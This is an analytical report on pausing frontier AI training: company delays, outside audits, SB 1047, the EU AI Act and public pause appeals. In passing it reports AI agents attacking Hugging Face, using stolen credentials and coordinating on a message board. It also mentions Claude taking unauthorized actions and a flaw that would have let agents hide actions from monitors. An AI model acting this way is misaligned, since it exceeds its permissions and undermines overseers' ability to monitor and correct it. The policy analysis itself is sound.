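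Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading in a volatile stock that had been listed for only 11 days proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders would punish any delay.

Delaying the start of pretraining is the easiest form of pause, because there is no running job to halt or checkpoint to protect, and the company can plan other work for the chips. An outside requester might therefore do better to ask for a stop between runs. But the developer decides when the run would have begun, so outsiders can't easily tell a six-week safety delay from a run that was going to be late anyway. Anthropic announced its delay at the end of the month in which pretraining was supposed to start.

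Amodei doesn't see any of this as a step towards stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the industry to slow down but calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic will again judge its own progress, and will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

### The 14-day wait

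In the same announcement, Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

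The rule directly covers internal inference, but only for two weeks. Older models can presumably keep helping with research during that time. A new model could also do other work, such as safety research, though it may be hard to tell which safety findings will also improve capabilities. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as capabilities work.

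The effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on how often new models arrive. If a company produces a frontier model every 120 days and uses each one to build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% at most, and by less if older models did useful work in the meantime. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, which would add between 50% and 75%. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, Anthropic's rule could double it. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have more if AI sped up development, as Amodei fears. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

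Outside evidence suggests that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

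### What outsiders could confirm

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, relies on Anthropic's own blog post for its account of the summer pause.

Outsiders have examined OpenAI's systems twice. In August, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July, so it is evidence about why OpenAI needed to pause, but it doesn't confirm that any training stopped.

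The investigators' experience is still useful for anyone designing a check on a pause. OpenAI first planned to give them two days, then invited them back twice because of gaps in the data, according to a passage from the report quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. They relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". Semafor reports that one of these systems played down an agent's use of stolen credentials partly because the agent had "approval from the board", but the board was a message board where the agents were plotting together. A verifier checking only whether a run has stopped has a simpler task, but would still need the right logs and enough time to read them.

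METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's assurance also does not cover any vulnerabilities that affected only its research systems, where the training takes place.

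OpenAI published the restart date on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did, and that relied on reports like these, could have stayed idle for 33 days before learning that OpenAI had resumed after 11.

Anthropic's delay may become easier to verify. The company agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR, and Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators might be able to see whether a pretraining run starts before January. None has publicly confirmed the delay, and a promise of access does not by itself allow evaluators to publish what they find.

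### What happened to the booked chips

Neither company has disclosed how many accelerators stood idle during these pauses, what other work it ran in place of the paused training, or whether a compute provider gave it any relief. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure and did not separate the cost of idle chips from that of engineering work. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that does not include the cost of the pause.

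Anthropic probably kept its chips busier during its two pauses than OpenAI did during its own. Anthropic could have run other RL tasks in place of the paused environments, and it had weeks to find uses for the chips it had set aside for pretraining. It has more customer demand than it can meet, so it may have lost little on the chips themselves. OpenAI's September pause is the most likely to have left chips idle, because it began without notice and stopped internal inference as well as RL training. OpenAI could still have moved some chips to serving customers or to smaller models.

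As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts, but its total compute spending would not show how it used the chips in December. A developer and a provider negotiating who pays for a future pause would have to work from estimates, since nobody has published the actual cost of a pause.

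## Shutdown powers in law: California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart training in 2026. California's legislature had tried to ensure that developers could stop by passing SB 1047, which would have required an off switch for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The EU's AI Act, which did become law, requires no off switch but lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model. Neither the bill nor the Act clearly lets an official order a developer to stop a training run.

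### What SB 1047 counted as a full shutdown

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative that the developer controls. Derivatives include exact copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. A full shutdown would therefore stop internal inference as well as training. The definition does not mention the booking of chips or the rent paid for them.

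Until 2027, a model was "covered" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

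A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would reach SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of NVIDIA's rating for its H100 chip in the arithmetic common in training. In June 2024, while legislators were debating the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of that threshold.

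### Separate duties for developers and compute providers

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. The bill did not define "promptly". The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol detailing when it would enact a full shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and show the state's Attorney General the full text on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Because recovery software restarts killed jobs automatically, the auditor would have needed to test whether a run stayed stopped.

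Compute providers had their own duties if they operated a "computing cluster", meaning machines that could train AI, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. The provider also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, repeat these checks for returning customers, and keep the records for seven years.

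The provider also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. This capability was broader than the developer's because it covered all of the customer's models on the cluster, including small ones. But the duty did not excuse the provider from its contract, so a customer cut off without a court order or a suspension clause could presumably sue for the lost capacity.

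The threshold for clusters was high. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for ordinary training arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to qualify. Lower-precision arithmetic would reduce that number, and the bill does not specify which rating to use. Meta's 16,384 Llama 3 GPUs would fall short on any of the chip's ratings. A cluster of that size, at the same 40% utilization, could still train a covered model in about six months, and the company renting it out would have had no duty to identify the customer or install a shutdown switch. A developer could also have split its run among several providers.

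The fines for providers were small too. The maximum for a first violation was $50,000, which a provider renting out 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each earns in 15 minutes. Later violations carried fines of up to $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million in total for related violations.

### Who could have ordered a shutdown

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown but left the decision to do so with them. No official could order one on their own authority. The Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction or "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". If a developer had begun training without a working off switch, a judge might have stopped the run until the developer added one.

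Stopping a developer that had a shutdown switch and refused to use it would have been harder. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing, for example, mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could have argued that continuing a dangerous run broke this duty. A court would then have had to assess what an unfinished model might do, perhaps before the run ended.

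Earlier drafts of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) were more explicit than the final bill. The April 2024 version would have barred developers from starting a training run if an unreasonable risk remained, and would have let a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights. A new state agency would also have issued guidance on what the governor could order in an AI emergency. The final bill would have banned releasing a model, or using it for most purposes, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

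| Version of SB 1047 | What a full shutdown stopped | Could a court order one? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Assembly committee's changes in June 2024 | The model, its copies and its derivatives on machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Yes, expressly |
| The committee's version | Training, the model, or derivatives under the developer's control | Yes, expressly, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
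| Passed in August 2024 | Training, plus the model and derivatives under the developer's control | Only through an injunction or other general relief |

SB 1047's first definition of "full shutdown" did not mention training. The committee added training while narrowing the rest of the definition, which made the bill more useful for pausing a run but weaker against models already in circulation.

The financial penalties might not have persuaded a determined developer to pause. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have claimed up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a $432 million run, the first penalty would have been at most $43 million. Idle chips would have cost $202 million during a six-week pause in that run, so continuing could have been cheaper unless a court also awarded damages.

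### Objections to the off switch

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would discourage developers from publishing open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. CalChamber feared that developers would have to build shutdown features into the models and might be liable for later uses they could not foresee or block. It found the exception for certain licences hard to interpret and too narrow.

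The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by rewriting the definition. Developers could put the switch in the hardware that trained or ran a model, and they did not have to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. The committee assured open-source users that their downloads would "not contain an immutable kill switch". Its draft still referred to "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it, and the final bill fixed this by adding "controlled by a developer".

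This addresses the complaint about shutdown but only part of the complaint about liability. The final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks, including derivatives they did not control. The concession on open models makes almost no difference to a training pause, though, because an unfinished model normally exists only on its developer's machines.

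CalChamber also criticized an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Developers had to decide before training whether a model qualified, but they could only learn what it could do by training it. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have needed an off switch, even if it expected the model to be harmless.

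A full shutdown would also have interrupted any outside service built on the model. The final bill required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it gave ordinary business customers no right to notice or compensation. Pausing only training would not affect those customers, since nobody outside the company depends on an unfinished model. The bill did not require developers to prepare for a training-only stop, but a company that could shut everything down could presumably stop training alone.

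Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its supporters considered its burden light. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". "Light-touch" is a fair description of the shutdown provisions, since the final text required a company to prepare for a stop but let the company decide whether to stop.

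### Telling the European Commission about a run

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

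The second trigger matters more for a pause. The 100,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so a notice sent two weeks later could arrive with the run well under way. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. It reasons that they have to allocate computing power in advance and so know roughly how much they will use. A developer that books chips for one particular run might therefore have to notify the Commission well before the run starts.

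The notice should give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the calculation. The guidelines do not require the developer to state where or when the run will take place, or which compute provider will host it, and a regulator would need those details to verify that training had stopped. A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. Citing planned safeguards is not enough, because under the guidelines they are a way to manage the risk, not proof that there is none.

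### Articles 91 to 93

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and delegates the work to its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to request information, evaluate models, demand changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company has to provide and by when. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request. If the company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

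Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request. The Commission can ask a company to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The company can offer its own commitments during its dialogue with the Commission, so a developer could propose a pause on terms it could accept.

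A company that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $46 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reached in the second quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion, roughly a quarter of the estimated cost to Anthropic of a six-week pause. Losing European customers would probably worry the company more than the fine.

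### Does the EU's power reach an unfinished model?

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines partly support this. Under them, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run and includes any later training by the same developer. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from the start of that run. Companies outside the EU's code of practice may also face more requests for evaluation access "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

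The Act's definitions support the opposite reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its obligations fall on a "provider", a company that puts a model on the market. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall is also hard to apply to a model that is not yet on the market. The guidelines cannot settle the conflict. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

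Whether the Commission could make a developer pause training probably depends on the run. It has its best case when a developer continues RL training on a model it already sells in Europe. The Act plainly covers that model, and the guidelines treat the new training as part of the model's lifecycle. If an evaluation found a serious risk, the Commission could argue that pausing the training was a suitable way to reduce it. Its case is weaker for the first pretraining run of a new model, even one meant for European customers. The Commission would have to persuade a court that the Act covers the unfinished model, that its testers can evaluate a checkpoint, and that "mitigation measures" include stopping work. A developer that never intends to sell the model in Europe has the easiest defence.

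The Act may apply even to a model that a company uses only internally. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe might count. A model that does only research probably would not, although research on the next product might be a borderline case.

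The Commission also relies on cooperation, and its guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training. A developer that wants a smooth European launch has a reason to listen. The Commission could also threaten to restrict the finished model, but that would have the same weakness as an American threat to require export licences.

### The code of practice

The European Commission describes its code of practice for general-purpose models as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

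The code addresses development more directly than Article 93 does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing a model, release it or use it. A signatory may therefore have to consider stopping a training run, but it sets the criteria and makes the decision itself.

The Commission could still use the code to pressure a developer. It says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. If a developer kept training after its own criteria called for a stop, the Commission could treat that as evidence of a breach without separately proving that the model was dangerous. Developers therefore have some reason to write vague criteria.

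Timing is also a problem. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the AI Office a detailed safety and security report before they put a model on the market. A report that arrives just before launch can help block a release, but it comes too late to pause pretraining. The earlier notice about training compute (FLOP) arrives in time but contains almost nothing about risk.

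### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents AI developers before the office and observed the process directly.

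Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the 30 or so companies, some of them Chinese, were questioned about safety and security, so it may have merged the two sets. Arab48 also notes that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

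On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". He did not threaten to stop any training. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

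The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This testing could matter more for a pause than the threat of a recall, because the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, Mätzler reports. An employee might tell the office about a dangerous training run long before the developer reports it.

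None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, mentions an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 93 request to restrict or recall a model. The Commission's power over finished models therefore appears untested, and it is doubtful whether that power extends to unfinished ones.

### Later state laws in the US

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek fines for violations, but the law does not require an off switch or let an official order a developer to stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans, incident reports and fines, and does not expressly give anyone the power to halt training.

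It is less certain whether Illinois's SB 315 would let a state official stop a training run. A duty to publish, report or accept an audit would not by itself create that power. Such duties could give an official a reason to ask for a pause, but the official, like an evaluator, would have to persuade the developer.

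## Public calls to pause: the 2023 open letter and the 2026 appeals

Anyone can ask all AI developers to stop training, but the request isn't binding. The best-known such request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The most prominent appeals in 2026 came from people inside the AI companies and mostly asked for less than a pause.

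### The wording of the 2023 letter

The letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not arrange the pause quickly.

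During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

The threshold is the weakest part of the design, because a developer could start a large run and honestly say that it did not expect to beat GPT-4. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training compute as a proxy. A compute limit is much easier to apply in advance, but OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so its rivals would have had to guess the limit.

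The letter also did not say who would verify the pause. It called for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, but developers and policymakers were to build this alongside the pause, and a verifier would have needed it on the first day.

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no test for resuming. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQs that the governance work would take longer than six months. If the protocols weren't ready when the six months ended in late September, a developer could have restarted training and reasonably claimed that it had done what the letter asked.

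The letter also did not address chips that developers had already booked. At the illustrative rate of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving a cluster the size of the one Meta later used for Llama 3 idle for 26 weeks would cost about $143 million. A developer could have reduced that cost by using the chips to train smaller models, which the letter allowed.

### Who signed, and what developers did next

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The count eventually reached 31,810. Some early names were fake because people shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. The institute also acknowledged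 that some genuine signatories had reservations.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its article, and no leading developer announced a pause in the months that followed. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This was close to the letter's request, but Altman was describing the company's own schedule, and an outsider could not have told whether the letter had changed anything.

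Google announced the same month that it was training Gemini, and it later presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. This is the clearest example of a developer going against the letter's request. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, but neither company claimed to have overtaken GPT-4 overall, so both models arguably fell outside the requested pause. Musk also announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

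OpenAI's leaders took up part of the idea two months after the letter. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of capability at the frontier, with a new organisation to back the agreement. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help with this. The plan included a verifier, which the letter lacked, but it set no date and did not involve stopping any current training run.

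### Was the letter a good idea?

The institute believed that developers would privately welcome a pause but were held back by competition, and that the pressure would ease if all of them committed in public. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that the pause concerned only a handful of developers. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for continuing. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since the biologists stopped their own work and didn't have to persuade competing companies.

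Other critics thought the letter fed hype about AI or distracted from existing harms such as discrimination. The institute replied that people could work on both those harms and the risks the letter raised, and that the risks deserved attention whether or not anyone called the systems "general intelligence".

Amodei (2026) later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. He said the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria.

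This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research. It is less convincing against a pause for building institutions, which was much of the letter's purpose. Auditors and a system for tracking compute can be put in place without a dangerous model to study. Six months would not have been long enough to build all the institutions, but some of what developers' employees asked for in 2026 was on the institute's list in 2023.

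### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

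The signatures carried more weight than most on the 2023 letter because some came from people who could influence whether a training run stopped. The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and senior staff at Meta and Google DeepMind. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

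The signatories' comments show that they had agreed on little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement was addressed to the government.

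Dawn Song of Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, said she signed because AI agents could enable attacks on a huge scale. She argued that tests such as CyberGym and ExploitGym show that agents can find and exploit real software flaws. OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face.

The signatures suggest that many people at the companies thought nobody yet had a workable way to slow down together. Sawyer's comment is enough to rule out counting them as 1,200 votes for a pause.

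### Amodei's proposals from June to November

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft, which must pass tests before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment but could not stop its training.

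Also in June, in an essay on AI systems that build their successors, the Anthropic Institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

The September essay appeared after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He wanted developers to slow down, and thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

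His plan had three steps. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators to check whether companies kept their safety commitments and to examine the training process as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. For the second step, Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption. He compared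 a possible international speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

Nobody outside the company could call a stop under this plan. An evaluator could report an alarming finding and perhaps publish it, but the company would decide what to do.

The second essay, on 30 November, came much closer to a power to halt training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out Amodei's five principles for a federal law:

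1. Developers would assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release. They would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
4. A significantly more powerful model could not help to improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The regulator could extend the wait considerably.
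5. The law would either cap the compute that developers spend on improving capabilities or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards.

Amodei prefers the second version of the fifth principle, in which a government agency sets the thresholds. The agency could presumably stop a run if tests showed that a model had passed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Auditors and embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to check that the run had stopped.

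The compute cap he rejects would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can count accelerator-hours, whereas a capability threshold requires testing checkpoints throughout the run. But a cap restricts harmless models too, and it would not stop a developer that finds a way to train a dangerous one with less compute. A law could use both, requiring capability tests for runs above a compute limit and stopping those that cross the capability threshold.

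The risk assessment before training may be the most practical part of the plan for anyone seeking a pause, because it would give a regulator a reason to look at a run before it starts, when a delay is least disruptive. But somebody has to be able to reject the assessment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit these reports and decide whether they were good enough. He suspects that a developer could write a report that met the rules without revealing much, and he has the same worry about the tests.

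He also thinks the companies have withheld some of the access they promised embedded evaluators because they have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the people who would check a pause have less access than promised. A legal duty to provide it might fix this, although the companies would still have secrets to protect.

thezvi's other complaint concerns Amodei's argument that a pause might let authoritarian states get ahead. This objection would disappear if those states stopped too, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. That would at least separate a practical objection, which verification might answer, from a belief that development should continue anyway.

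### Altman and Brockman's thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limiting how much smarter than people an AI system may become, with the limit able to rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Their reason for a limit, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

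The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that, according to OpenAI, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The first threshold could therefore delay a developer for a long time if somebody enforced it.

To place the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

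perplexity = exp(−average log probability the model gave to each token)

A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress despite the commercial sensitivity.

Pachocki has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. For example, two models might assign the same probability to a passage, with a total natural log of −500. If the first developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the perplexity is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the second developer's software splits it into 200 longer tokens, the perplexity is exp(2.5), or about 12.2. A rule based on raw perplexity would therefore rate the two models very differently, even though they predicted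 the passage equally well. Measuring per character would remove this problem, provided everyone used the same secret test passages.

Perplexity also suits pretraining better than RL training. A model can learn to carry out cyberattacks through RL without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so the other evaluations would have to detect that new ability. OpenAI's summer pauses concerned RL, so perplexity is a strange choice for the main measure.

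The proposal does not specify who could call a stop. UA.News notes that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, but OpenAI does not name anyone to judge this. Altman and Brockman say that the laboratories should not decide alone how far AI may surpass people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They also complain that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing in September without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, which is a good argument for an outside verifier.

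### Which appeals a developer could have acted on

| Appeal | Addressee | Start date | Scope | Verifier | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, then governments | Immediately | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None named | At least six months, with no test for resuming |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government | None | Tools for slowing automated AI research | None named | None |
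| Amodei, September 2026 | Frontier developers, then governments | None for slowing down | The pace of capability improvements, with training allowed to continue | Embedded evaluators | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US Congress | None | Models without adequate safeguards; use of new models to build successors | A regulator, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Adequate safeguards; 60 to 90 days for the wait, unless extended |
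| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Mainly other developers | None | Progress past each capability threshold | None named | Sufficient safeguards |

Only the 2023 letter gave a start date. A developer could have complied the same afternoon by closing its training queue, but it could not have proved to a rival that it had done so. Amodei's November plan has the best answers on verification and resumption, but it needs an Act of Congress and an agency before it can stop any training.

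A future appeal could borrow from both the 2023 letter and the 2026 appeals. It might ask named developers to stop training runs above a stated number of FLOP on a given date and to let evaluators already inside the companies confirm the stop. It might also set the tests for restarting. Such an appeal would make it obvious who had refused, though it would not make anyone comply.

### Charges of self-interest

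Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. Others suspected marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most specific version of this charge. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed pretraining run, and that Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October share prospectus, before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry. As Tech Trenches accepts, the prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a company that misleads investors risks legal trouble.

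The blog also offers an innocent explanation for part of the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track them had to buy it.

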